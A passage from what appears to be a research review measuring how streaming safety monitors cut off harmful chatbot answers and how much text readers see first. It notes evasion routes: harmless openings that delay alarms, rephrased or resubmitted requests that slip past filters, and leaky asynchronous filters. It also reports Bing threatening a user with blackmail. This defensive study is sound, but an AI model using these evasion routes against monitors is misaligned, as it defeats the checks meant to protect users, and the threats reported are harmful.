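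The figure of 75 words is the alarm's position in the answer, so the detection delay depends on where the harm begins. If the harm begins at word 70, an alarm at word 75 is five words late. If it begins at word 20, the same alarm is 55 words late, and if it begins at word 90, the alarm comes before any harmful text exists. Li, Sheng and colleagues found that harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers in their dataset and that nearly half the sentences were harmful. The harm there often starts early, so in many cases some of the first 75 words were probably harmful.

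Alibaba's group reports even earlier alarms. Of the harmful answers that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86.3 percent within the first tenth of the text and 92.3 percent within the first fifth. In a 300-word answer, the first tenth is 30 words. These percentages leave out the harmful answers the monitor missed. They too count from the start of the answer, so they don't measure how much harmful text came before the alarm.

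Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, offer an explanation for such early alarms. They collected 41,944 answers from seven language models and trained five classifiers to recognise the harmful ones. They showed each classifier the first 10 percent of an answer, then the first 20 percent, and so on. With 30 percent of the text, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95 percent of their full-text score, which measures how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless answers across all possible thresholds.

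The first words of an answer often show whether the model is refusing ("I can't help with") or complying ("Sure! Here is how"). The user's request is also informative, since four of the five classifiers did far better than chance when they saw only the request. The fifth, Llama Guard, got almost no information from the request but was the best of the five once it could read the answer.

Mishra and colleagues tested the classifiers at fixed points and did not run a monitor that actually stops answers. They say they did not measure how much harmful text such a monitor would let through before a stop. They found that the information a monitor needs is often available early, which gives reason to expect short delays. They also warn that an attacker who knows when the checks take place could ask for a harmless introduction first.

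### Early alarms, false alarms and misses

An alarm that comes before the harm keeps all the harmful text from the reader, but it can also mean that the monitor is guessing. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, asked people to mark the unsafe tokens in 300 harmful answers where the harm was easy to locate, then compared the first marked token with the point where each monitor raised an alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise alarms before anything harmful had appeared. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which makes these monitors react to single suspicious words whatever the context. The alarms of their own monitor, NExT-Guard, followed the human marks more closely.

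If that explanation is right, the two early monitors should also interrupt many harmless answers that contain suspicious words. Alibaba's group tested this while evaluating PGuard. The first two columns of the table show how often each monitor interrupted harmless answers from two general collections, Alpaca (simple instructions) and WildChat (real conversations with chatbots). The last column shows the same rate for XSTest, a collection of safe answers that resemble unsafe ones.

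| Monitor | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| PGuard, all versions | 0.1–0.2% | 4.4–5.4% | 1.4–2.4% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 1.5% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| NExT-Guard | 0.4% | 8.1% | 58.4% |

The Streaming Content Monitor interrupts many harmless conversations, as Fang and colleagues would expect. Qwen3Guard-Stream rarely does, so the request and the opening words probably trigger its early alarms more than isolated suspicious words do. NExT-Guard had the most natural timing in its creators' test, yet it flagged more than half of the safe answers in XSTest. That figure needs some caution, because Alibaba's group was testing a competitor and had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold itself. Even so, a monitor that times its alarms well on harmful answers can still flag many harmless ones.

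A service can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. When Li, Sheng and colleagues raised k, their monitor stepped in only after more harmful tokens had appeared. The share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84 to 98 percent, but the share of harmful answers it caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent. The researchers suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service, where needless interruptions annoy people.

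Kavumba and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they changed StreamGuard's training target. Using the worst of the sampled continuations instead of the average raised on-time alarms from 92.6 to 95.1 percent and cut misses from 4.9 to 3.8 percent, but it also raised false alarms on XSTest from 4.5 to 6.8 percent. Using the mildest continuation lowered false alarms only slightly, to 4.1 percent, while on-time alarms dropped to 82.5 percent. Beyond a certain point, making the monitor more reluctant to interrupt greatly reduces protection and spares few harmless answers.

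False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use than the test percentages suggest, because test sets contain so many harmful answers. About 44 percent of the answers in the dataset of Li, Sheng and colleagues are harmful. Suppose that only 100 of every 10,000 answers are harmful, which is probably still too many for an ordinary chatbot. At ToRA's 5 percent limit, the monitor would catch about 84 of them and interrupt 495 harmless answers, so only one alarm in seven would be correct. At the 1 percent limit, it would interrupt only 99 harmless answers, but it would miss about 40 harmful ones instead of 16, and the median delay would rise from 5 to 8 tokens.

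Even those limits may not hold in use. With thresholds that kept false alarms to 5 percent on one collection of harmless answers, ToRA flagged 8.3 percent of another. A company that sets its threshold on old conversations can likewise expect a different false alarm rate from the one it chose when its users or its language model change.

Having a second monitor review flagged answers reduces false alarms without lowering the first monitor's sensitivity. In one test, PGuard flagged 0.215 percent of harmless Alpaca answers, and a slower monitor that reviewed only those cut the figure to 0.056 percent. Because the second monitor checks only flagged answers, it cannot catch harmful ones that the first missed. It also takes time, during which the service must either pause the answer or let it continue. Waiting for several suspicious tokens in a row is a way to confirm an alarm that takes less computation.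 In the versions of PGuard that use one kind of memory for earlier tokens, scores stayed high for at least 20 tokens in more than 95 percent of flagged answers. Waiting for five such tokens would therefore lose few genuine alarms, but it would delay each by about four tokens.

### What commercial services do

Two of the largest commercial services by default check text before they show it. The slow Azure streams described earlier suggested that Azure's standard filter releases text only in checked chunks. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through Azure, confirms this.

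Developers can switch to the asynchronous filter, which lets text through while it is still checking it. Microsoft guarantees that this filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At six characters per word, including the space, that is about 167 words or 222 tokens, which a chatbot writing 50 tokens per second produces in about four and a half seconds. By comparison, ToRA's median delay was 5 tokens.

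The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, because 1,000 characters is an upper limit and 5 tokens is a median. Many of Microsoft's signals may come well before that limit. The guarantee also covers only violations that the filter recognises.

In an example from Microsoft, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the words start to arrive one by one. The filter then reports on 991 characters at once, identifies protected material and ends the stream. By then, the application has already received that text. Microsoft therefore strongly recommends that developers act on these reports, for example by redacting text already on the screen. It also warns that its promise to protect customers against copyright claims might not cover material flagged after the fact.

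The guide recommends the standard filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that cannot remove text later. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, where speed matters more and the application has other safeguards.

Amazon offers the same choice on Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode scans each chunk before sending it to the user. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds inappropriate content. This stops the answer but does not withdraw what the user has already received. AWS gives no limit for how late the block may come. AWS also says the asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information such as personal data, presumably because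 masking has to happen before the text is sent.

NVIDIA's guardrail software for developers has a stream-first option, which shows the text and then checks it in chunks of, for example, 200 tokens. With chunks of that size, much of the delay comes from waiting for a chunk to fill. When harmful text begins at the start of a chunk, nearly 200 more tokens appear before the check can begin, compared with only a few when it begins near the end. If harmful text is equally likely to begin anywhere in a chunk, the average delay is about 100 tokens, or 75 words, even if the check is instant and never wrong. Smaller chunks would shorten the delay, but they would require more checks and give the filter less text to work with each time.

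## Working out what has been read by the time of the cut

How much harmful text a person reads before a cut depends on how fast the text streams, how fast the person reads, where the harm begins and how long the cut takes to happen. Researchers have measured most of these separately, but nobody has measured the combined result for a chatbot. The counts of exposed and read words below are therefore calculated from these four factors, and they are only as accurate as the values used.

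### The formulas

Let r be the speed at which text appears and v the speed at which the person reads, both in tokens per second. The harm begins after h tokens, and the monitor raises the alarm d tokens later. The cut takes effect on the screen L seconds after that. If the clock starts when the first token appears, the cut comes at

T = (h + d) ÷ r + L seconds.

The stream keeps running during the lag and adds another rL tokens, so at the moment of the cut

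exposed text = d + rL tokens.

This amount doesn't depend on where in the answer the harm begins. It can't exceed the amount of harmful text in the answer, and it is zero if the alarm comes so early that the sum is negative.

The lag L covers the time the monitor takes to finish its check and the time the service's software takes to act on the alarm. It leaves out the trip from the server to the browser, as long as the order to cut travels the same route as the text, because the trip then delays both equally.

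A person who starts at the top as soon as text appears, and reads steadily, has covered vT tokens by the time of the cut. The harmful part of that is

harmful text read from the top = vT − h tokens,

or nothing if vT is smaller than h. *TokenFlow* (2025), a system for scheduling the work of AI servers, uses the same simplified reader, who begins at the first token and then consumes text at a fixed rate. Real eyes move less evenly, but over a second or two the difference is at most a few words.

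Someone who is already watching the newest line when the harm begins has harmful text in front of them for d/r + L seconds, and reads at most

harmful text read at the newest line = v × (d ÷ r + L) tokens.

Neither reader can read more than the exposed text. The second formula gives a high estimate of how much the person reads, since it assumes that they start on the first harmful word at once and aren't distracted by the words appearing after it.

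### An ordinary chatbot

This example uses a stream of 80 tokens per second, near the top of the range for ordinary chatbots, and an average reader at 5.3 tokens per second. The harmful text begins after 100 tokens, or 75 words. The monitor detects it after 7 more tokens, the median for Qwen3Guard-Stream when Zibakhsh and colleagues limited false alarms to 5 percent. The lag of 0.3 seconds is an assumption.

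The cut then comes at 107 ÷ 80 + 0.3 = 1.64 seconds, with 7 + 80 × 0.3 = 31 harmful tokens on the screen. That is about 23 words, of which 5 appeared before the alarm and 18 during the lag.

By then, the person reading from the top has read fewer than nine tokens and is still in the first sentence. They would need 19 seconds to reach the harmful part. If the service withdraws the text, they will have read none of the harmful part. If the service only stops the answer, they reach it about 17 seconds after the cut and can read all 23 words.

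The person watching the newest line has had the harmful text in view for 0.39 seconds, long enough to read two tokens, or one or two words.

A fast skimmer reads more before the cut. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, asked 200 native English speakers to read chatbot passages as they streamed and to keep adjusting the speed until it felt right. A stream of 6 words per second was fast enough for 65 percent of the readers, and 13.2 words per second was fast enough for 95 percent. The second figure happens to match the median top speed for short paragraphs in Rubin and Turano's experiment. At 13.2 words per second, a skimmer who is already on the newest line reads about five harmful words before the cut.

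Even that may be too high for most skimmers. Xiao and Yang asked people which speed they liked but did not test what they understood, and readers may well prefer text that appears a little faster than they read.

### Slow and very fast streams

At 5 tokens per second, the average reader keeps up with the stream. With the other numbers unchanged, the cut comes after 21.7 seconds and leaves 8.5 harmful tokens on the screen, or about six words, all of which the reader has already read. Withdrawing the text then does little except stop the reader from copying or rereading it.

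At 1,000 tokens per second, the cut comes after 0.41 seconds, when 307 harmful tokens, or about 230 words, have appeared. The reader at the top has read one or two harmless words. The reader at the newest line has had 0.31 seconds to see harmful text, enough to read about one word of it, or four for the skimmer.

A faster stream therefore exposes more text and leaves the reader less time to read it. As the speed rises from 5 to 1,000 tokens per second, the exposed text grows from 6 words to 230, while an average reader at the newest line goes from reading six words to reading one. Whether fast streaming makes a cut less useful depends on whether the text stays on the screen after the cut.

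### Harm in the first sentence

The reader at the top was safe in the ordinary case because 75 harmless words came first. Many harmful answers have no such introduction. In the test set behind the 7-token delay, the first sentence was already unsafe in 91 percent of the answers. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), about another monitor, also reports that most unsafe answers turn harmful near the start. That monitor's developers had to construct examples with a long safe opening because so few existed.

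If the first token is harmful, h is zero and the top line is also the newest line. At 80 tokens per second, the cut comes after 0.39 seconds, when the same 23 words have appeared. By then the average reader has read one or two of them, and the fast skimmer about five.

A short harmless opening is enough to change that. Setting vT equal to h gives the latest onset that a reader starting at the top can reach before the cut:

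h = exposed text × v ÷ (r − v).

For the average reader, this is 31 × 5.3 ÷ 74.7, or about two tokens. If the harm begins after the second token, this reader sees none of it before the service withdraws the text. For the fast skimmer, the limit is about nine tokens, or six to seven words. An opening such as "Sure, here is a simple way to do that" is long enough to protect both readers, provided the service removes the text.

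### A filter that is 1,000 characters late

Microsoft's asynchronous filter can send its signal about 1,000 characters, or 167 words, late. An ordinary chatbot streams that much in 2.8 seconds at 80 tokens per second, but an average person needs 42 seconds to read it. With the 0.3-second lag included, a signal that late leaves 246 tokens exposed, or about 185 words, which is enough for a complete short recipe.

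If the harmful text begins after 75 words, someone reading from the top has read none of it when the response is cut off at 4.3 seconds. Someone reading the newest line has had three seconds to read it, enough for 12 words at an average pace and about 40 for the skimmer. If the response opens with the harmful text, everyone is at the newest line, so the same figures apply to people who start at the top.

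The table puts the cases side by side, in words.

| Case | Time of cut | Left on screen by a stop | Read before a withdrawal, from the top | Read before a withdrawal, at the newest line | Same, fast skimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens per second, harm after 75 words | 1.6 s | 23 | 0 | 1–2 | 5 |
| 5 tokens per second, harm after 75 words | 21.7 s | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 tokens per second, harm after 75 words | 0.4 s | 230 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
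| 80 tokens per second, harm from the first word | 0.4 s | 23 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 5 |
| 1,000-character delay, harm after 75 words | 4.3 s | 185 | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| 1,000-character delay, harm from the first word | 3.1 s | 185 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

*ADTGuard* (2026), which describes another token-by-token monitor, gives an example of text that remains after a stop. A language model was writing a 236-token answer with suggestions for euphemistic ridicule. The monitor's risk score rose with each suggestion and passed the threshold at token 105. The system withheld that token and everything after it, including six more suggestions, but the first four had already been shown. At 80 tokens per second, the first 104 tokens would have appeared in 1.3 seconds, by which time an average reader would have read about five words. Because the system stopped the answer but left the earlier text in place, the reader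 could go on to read all four suggestions in about 20 seconds.

### Answers that the monitor misses

All of these cases assume that the alarm comes. When it doesn't, the person can read the whole answer, and no cut or removal limits what they take in. If c is the share of harmful answers that the monitor catches, and M is the amount of harmful text in an answer that it misses, then

expected exposure = c × (d + rL) + (1 − c) × M.

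Suppose the monitor catches 84 percent of harmful answers after 31 tokens have been exposed, and the other 16 percent run to 300 harmful tokens each. The expected exposure per harmful answer is 0.84 × 31 + 0.16 × 300, or about 26 + 48 = 74 tokens. Holding text back until the monitor has checked it would remove at most the 26 tokens that come from caught answers. Lowering the miss rate from 16 to 6 percent would reduce exposure by about as much without holding any text back.

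The figure of 300 tokens is a reasonable assumption. The harmful answers that Li, Sheng and colleagues collected average about 555 tokens, and 46 percent of the sentences in them are harmful, which comes to about 255 harmful tokens per answer if harmful and harmless sentences are equally long. The answers that monitors miss may differ from the average. Monitors might mostly miss borderline material, and 300 tokens of that would do less damage than 300 tokens of an obvious bomb recipe.

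The next table gives the average number of tokens of harmful text that a person can read per harmful answer, for each of the three possible actions under different conditions. For withdrawal, it uses an average reader who is at the newest line when the harm begins. The second row uses the stricter limit of 1 percent false alarms, at which Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 61 percent of harmful answers with a median delay of 17 tokens. The third row combines the 1,000-character delay with a catch rate of 84 percent, which is hypothetical because Microsoft guarantees only how late a signal can be.

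| Monitor | Stop | Withdraw | Perfect holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 84%, delay of 7 tokens | 74 | 50 | 48 |
| Catches 61%, delay of 17 tokens | 142 | 119 | 117 |
| Catches 84%, delay of 1,000 characters | 255 | 62 | 48 |

With a quick monitor, withdrawing the text does almost as well by this measure as never showing it, with a difference of less than two tokens per harmful answer. With the late filter, the difference grows to 14 tokens, and a service that only stops the answer lets through about four times as much text as one that withdraws it.

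The second row shows why a service should be careful about reducing false alarms. Moving to the stricter limit nearly doubles the exposure after a stop. Almost all of the increase comes from answers that the monitor no longer catches, which no buffer can keep from readers.

These averages use the median delays that Zibakhsh and colleagues report. The mean delay is probably longer because of a few very late alarms, so the true figures for stopping are likely somewhat higher.

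### Counting exposure directly

Researchers have measured exposure to AI-generated video instead of calculating it. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that generates each clip in seven chunks and shows each chunk as soon as it is ready. A clip has 81 frames and lasts about five seconds.

Cao and colleagues define exposure as the number of harmful frames shown before a guard stops the clip. If the guard never acts, they count harmful frames to the end. Their measure therefore includes exposure from both late and missed alarms, as does the formula for expected exposure.

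An automatic judge combining image classifiers with a video language model decided which frames were harmful. The researchers then applied each defence to the same 599 clips, of which 374 came from requests for harmful content and 225 from harmless requests. The table gives the averages for the 374 and the share of harmless clips that each defence interrupted. The times in seconds are calculated from the playback speed of 16 frames per second.

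| Defence | Harmful frames shown | Seconds | Harmless clips interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 2.9 | 0% |
| Image checker on every frame | 9.36 | 0.6 | 1.3% |
| Small guard that stops the clip itself | 6.61 | 0.4 | 4.4% |
| Small guard that calls a video model | 2.35 | 0.15 | 0.4% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 0.06 | 1.8% |

The small guard reads the generator's internal calculations, which adds almost no overhead. When it flags a chunk, the system holds that chunk while the video model checks it, which takes about a third of a second. This way, the video model checked only about 5 frames of a typical harmless clip instead of 80. When the researchers ran the same number of checks on randomly chosen chunks, 37 harmful frames still got through, so nearly all the benefit came from using the guard to choose which chunks to check.

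The average of 2.35 frames comes from an uneven distribution. Viewers would have seen no harmful frames in 81 percent of the 374 clips, and an average of about 12, or three quarters of a second, in the other 19 percent. An average for text would probably combine a similar split, with readers seeing a few words of most answers and hundreds of words of the missed ones.

A low exposure figure can reflect an easy test. A filter that checked only the request did even better than the video model, with no exposure, because the harmful requests in this test openly named the harmful content. Cao and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the requests that the filter had blocked, and 154 of 366 got through. The clips from those requests showed an average of 14.93 harmful frames with the filter alone and 2.59 with the small guard and the video model.

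The numbers also depend on who decides what is harmful. When another model labelled the frames, the figure for the undefended system was 29 at one setting and 61 at a stricter one, but the defences ranked in the same order. Fifty people also judged a sample that included 70 complete clips. By their judgement, the undefended system showed 48.6 frames after the harm began, the guard with the video model showed 3.1, and the video model on every chunk showed 1.2. Comparisons between defences are more reliable than any single count, and the same is surely true of text, where people disagree about where the harm begins.

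Viewers see video frames at the pace at which they play, so the frames shown are a fair measure of the frames seen. That part of the method doesn't carry over to text, where the number of words shown and the number seen can differ by a factor of ten or more. A similar study of chatbots would need to count the harmful words on the screen at the time of the cut, then use an eye tracker to count how many of them people had looked at.

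A test of how much people read before the cut should also let them try again. In the video study, an attacker who kept resubmitting the same request raised the total exposure from 2.53 frames to 8.28. A chatbot user can also repeat a question, and may see a slightly different part of the answer each time.

### Which assumptions matter most

The lag has a large effect on the exposed text and is the least certain of the inputs. At 80 tokens per second and with a 7-token detection delay, a lag of 0.05 seconds would leave 11 harmful tokens on the screen, and a lag of one second would leave 87. Increasing the detection delay to 17 tokens would add only ten. With the 7-token delay, the lag accounts for more of the exposed text than the monitor does at any speed above 23 tokens per second. A company that wants to leave less on the screen may gain more from acting faster on alarms than from buying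 a faster monitor.

The detection delay can also be negative. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a test with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. In the harmful answers, the basic version of the monitor typically raised its first alarm 40 tokens before the harm began. With the 0.3-second lag, an alarm 24 tokens early is enough to reduce exposure to zero. But this monitor was reacting to the request, not the answer. It told the two answers apart in only 13.9 percent of the pairs, so its early alarms are weak evidence of how soon a monitor can recognise harmful text.

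Reading speed matters much less. *DiSCo* (2025), a paper on delivering streamed text, uses 4 to 5 tokens per second for readers aged 25 to 44. Using 4 tokens per second instead of 5.3 would lower the number that an average reader at the newest line has read by the cut from two to one and a half. Tripling the speed adds only a few words, unless the filter is very late.

Where people look matters more, at least when the service withdraws the text. With the 1,000-character delay and harmful text that starts after 75 words, someone reading from the top sees none of the harmful text, while someone skimming the newest line sees about 40 words of it. The share of users who read each way is unknown.

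Some recent evidence suggests that few people follow the newest line of a fast stream. For *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 programmers about their experience with AI-generated code. Sixty percent said they wait until the code is complete before reading it, because it appears too fast or too slowly to follow. One said that 50 lines can appear in less than a second. Several switch to another tab while they wait. People may behave differently with prose, because it makes sense from the first sentence, while half a program often doesn't.

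Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track people's eyes as they read chatbot answers. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer, especially when the answer was long. But individuals differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some jumped back and forth, and some barely read the answer. Chang and colleagues scaled every session to the same length, which makes it hard to tell where people were looking in the first second or two.

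If most users wait for the answer to finish before reading it, the formulas overestimate what people read before a withdrawal. Waiting doesn't protect these users when the answer is only stopped, because the 23 or 185 words are still there when they start reading.

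## What removing shown text achieves, and which harms remain

Removing harmful text that has already been shown leaves the reader with less of it than just stopping the response does, but only if the text actually disappears when the service orders its removal and nobody has kept a copy. Users of Bing and DeepSeek have saved and published answers that vanished in front of them. Even quick removal can come too late when a few words are enough to cause harm.

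### Who removes the text

A company that runs a language model can't clear the screen of another company's app. It can only send a signal, and the app has to act on it. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* tells developers to stop the model at once when a check finds a threat, then revoke any harmful text already on the screen or replace it with a prepared response.

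Alibaba Cloud's design checks each batch of text before showing it, so there should be little to remove. But a batch can look harmless by itself and prove harmful when the next one arrives, which is probably why the company's guide mentions removal at all. One of the guide's two methods sends overlapping stretches of text to the moderation service, so each check includes some earlier text.

Microsoft's asynchronous filter reports where the affected text starts and ends, which helps an app find what to remove, but these positions are coarse. In the song lyrics example, an app that blanks the whole reported range will remove about 165 words, even if only one line is a problem. The positions are also counted from the start of the user's prompt, so a developer who counts from the start of the answer will remove the wrong words.

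According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when one of the company's classifiers interrupts Claude, the app receives the partial text, a marker that the response ended in a refusal, and details such as the category of harm. The developer must then reset the conversation, because Claude will otherwise keep refusing. Anthropic also suggests showing a friendly message or passing the request to another Claude model. The sample code clears the program's record of the conversation but not the display, so any partial text already shown stays there unless the developer adds code to remove it.

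The app also has to receive the signal to remove the text. If a phone loses its connection just after a harmful sentence appears, the sentence will stay on the screen at least until the app reconnects. If the app clears the screen but not the saved conversation, the text will come back when the user reopens the chat.

### What a removal cannot reach

The user's device often holds more text than the page shows. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) asked five Chinese chatbots 80 politically sensitive questions in March 2025, each in English and in two written forms of Chinese. They recorded what appeared on the page and what the servers sent.

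All five services blocked some answers after part or all of the text had reached the user's machine. DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked answers were on average almost as long as their complete ones. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, it sent a complete two-sentence answer, but the page ended up showing only a content warning. Baidu's chatbot sent full answers but displayed only part of them, sometimes only a word or two.

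Some services also blocked answers after a web search but before the first word. The search results had already arrived by then, averaging 27 links per question for Kimi. Most users would not notice this without the browser's developer tools.

A user needs no technical skill to copy a paragraph, take a screenshot or film the screen with a second phone. The app may also have put the first line into a notification or sent the conversation to the user's other devices. A removal signal for the chat window won't delete any of these copies unless the developer has planned for it, and it can't delete a screenshot at all or make people forget what they have read.

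An app that reads answers aloud can't withdraw a sentence that the user has already heard. But it speaks at roughly 150 words per minute, much more slowly than a chatbot writes. If the harmful part begins after 75 words, the voice takes 30 seconds to reach it. In the example of the ordinary chatbot, the order to cut came after 1.6 seconds. The app therefore has plenty of time to drop the harmful sentences, as long as it discards the speech waiting in its queue.

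### Answers that vanished in front of users

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened the philosophy professor Seth Lazar with blackmail, hacking and ruin, then deleted the message, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that a stock apology replaced it. Lazar had recorded the screen and posted the video on Twitter, where anyone could still watch the threat. The part TIME quotes is 20 words long and takes about five seconds to read, but one second is enough to read "I can blackmail you".

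In the same month, Bing sent the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose a message about unleashing nuclear war. LBC reported that a safety override deleted it. Roose said the exchange left him "deeply unsettled" and that he struggled to sleep afterwards. But the chatbot had also repeatedly told him it loved him, so it is impossible to tell how much of his distress came from the deleted message.

Some of Bing's removals were faster. A tester for Tom's Hardware saw the app erase provocative comments before they had finished appearing.

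Many more people saw answers vanish in January 2025, when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) describes paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang that appeared and then were abruptly replaced by a stock message. In a test by the news agency AFP, an accurate list of the allegations disappeared "after a couple seconds" (Taipei Times, 2025). These removals enforced political censorship and didn't protect readers from harm, but a safety team would withdraw text in much the same way.

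Li (2025) gives the most detailed account in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, a test for the German broadcaster DW. DeepSeek wrote 662 words on Taiwan's status, 677 on the camps in Xinjiang and 800 on Tibet, and deleted each answer only after finishing it. The answers on Xinjiang and Tibet stayed visible for about two seconds after they were finished.

Readers could read the answer while it was appearing, as well as in the two seconds between its completion and its deletion. If DeepSeek generated 50 tokens per second, the 677 words took 18 seconds to appear and were deleted about 20 seconds after the answer began. By then, an average person reading from the top would have read about 80 words, and a fast skimmer about 265. If the stream was slower, both would have read more.

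Li quotes whole sentences from several of the deleted answers, which suggests that Li saved or recorded the text. The quotations are therefore evidence of what a prepared person can capture. None of these journalists measured how much a surprised reader would have taken in. The reports also can't show how often withdrawal works, because there is little to report when an answer vanishes before its reader reaches the sensitive part.

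Ablove and colleagues asked every question five times, which gives a better idea of how reliable such filters are. In 349 cases, a service blocked the answer partway at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. The model words its answer differently each time and doesn't always write the phrases that trigger the filter. A user who asks again may therefore get an answer that stays, although the service may have blocked the question at an earlier stage in some of the repeated runs.

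The deletions also seem to depend on the online service. Meyer reports that a small version of DeepSeek's model, running on a laptop, answered questions about Xinjiang and Tiananmen Square. The small version is a different model, so the comparison is not exact, but a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot delete text generated entirely on a laptop.

### Whether a deletion makes people curious

A visible deletion can draw attention to what the service wanted to hide. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on Chinese chatbots, describes how its testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, then the whole text vanished just as it reached "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name. The deletion was fast, but its timing revealed which name had caused it, and it removed the harmless names as well.

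People also pay more attention to something they expect to lose. In a study by Barnea, Meyer and Nave, which Wharton Human-AI Research summarises, people who were told they could view content only once spent about 25 percent more time on sponsored Facebook content and almost 50 percent more on a picture from an IKEA catalogue. They also understood and remembered the content better.

Unlike the participants in that study, who knew about the limit in advance, someone whose chatbot answer vanishes for the first time has no warning. After two or three removals, a user may begin to read faster or take screenshots. Li ends by advising people who use DeepSeek in English to save their answers quickly.

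Visible removals may also improve users' behavior. According to the University of Florida, a study of about 10,000 Reddit users found that they tended to break fewer rules after having a post removed, especially if they received an explanation. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. A chatbot user might likewise learn what the service won't provide, or might learn only to rephrase the next request.

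Neither study tested whether people go looking for text they have seen disappear. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same harmless answer, deleting a paragraph from it, and showing a notice to only one group. Comparing the share of people in each group who asked for the missing paragraph would show how much the notice adds to their curiosity.

### Harms that need only a few words

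The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying in 2023 that Bing was defaming real people, leaving users deeply disturbed and sometimes suggesting that they harm others. Any of these harms needs only a single sentence, unlike a dangerous procedure, which may take a page to explain.

The table compares several harms by length. The lengths are illustrative, and the reading times assume an average reader at four words per second.

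| Harm | Words needed | Time to read | Typical setting | What withdrawal adds to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, threat or graphic phrase | 4 | 1 s, or a single glance | Schools, companion apps | Protects readers who haven't reached it |
| Private name and phone number | 3 | A glance | Customer service | Makes it harder to note down |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 10 | 2.5 s | Companion apps | Protects readers who haven't reached it, prevents rereading |
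| False dose or price | 15 | 4 s | Health advice, customer service | Makes room for a correction |
| Dangerous instructions | 300 | 75 s | General chatbots | Little, if the stop comes early |

Removing a response quickly will probably keep a child from reading a slur in the third paragraph, but not one in the opening line. A classmate who took a screenshot can also share the slur long after the app has removed it. Schools therefore have more reason than most to want the service to hold text back until a monitor has checked it.

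A phone number can be read quickly, but most people can't remember ten unfamiliar digits after one glance, so removing the number quickly may protect it from someone who came across it by chance. A name is much easier to remember. Removal doesn't protect the number from someone who asked for it and was ready to copy it.

A sentence encouraging self-harm could hurt someone in crisis in the two or three seconds it takes to read. Short replies can also hurt in other ways. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that Microsoft was investigating disturbing messages from its Copilot chatbot, including a reply to a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder.

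The message that replaces the removed text matters a great deal. A distressed person who sees an answer replaced by "Let's talk about something else" may feel rejected. A companion app needs a message that fits the situation and offers a way to reach a human. Even helpful stock messages can be wrong for the situation. When the tester for Tom's Hardware asked Bing how it would harm its enemies, the chatbot offered suicide prevention resources, as if the tester were at risk.

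### False claims that the reader already believes

If a chatbot states a wrong dose and the reader believes it, deleting the sentence does not correct the belief. Psychologists have studied a similar problem, called the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on a claim after a correction.

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the usual test. Participants read about a warehouse fire, and some of them learn that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it. A later statement corrects this for one group and not for another, while a third group never reads about the liquids at all. The researchers then ask questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and count how often people draw on the false cause. The effect that remains is

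continued influence = reliance after a correction − reliance without ever seeing the claim.

If readers no longer rely on a claim after it is corrected, the correction has worked completely. Corrections usually reduce reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of people who never saw it. The claim can keep influencing even people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, and people who were warned about this effect beforehand. *Vaccination against misinformation*, however, describes the reduction as slight, with some corrections having no effect.

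The strength of the effect varies with the kind of claim. In the three experiments reported in *Did he or didn't he?*, a single false negative claim about a person greatly worsened people's impressions of him. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none in the other two, and an analysis of all three together was inconclusive. A chatbot that defames someone may therefore be able to undo much of the damage to a reader's opinion by clearly retracting the accusation.

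A false explanation may be harder to correct, because removing it leaves a gap in the reader's understanding of what happened. Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read an invented news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The report first blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals and later withdrew the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger.

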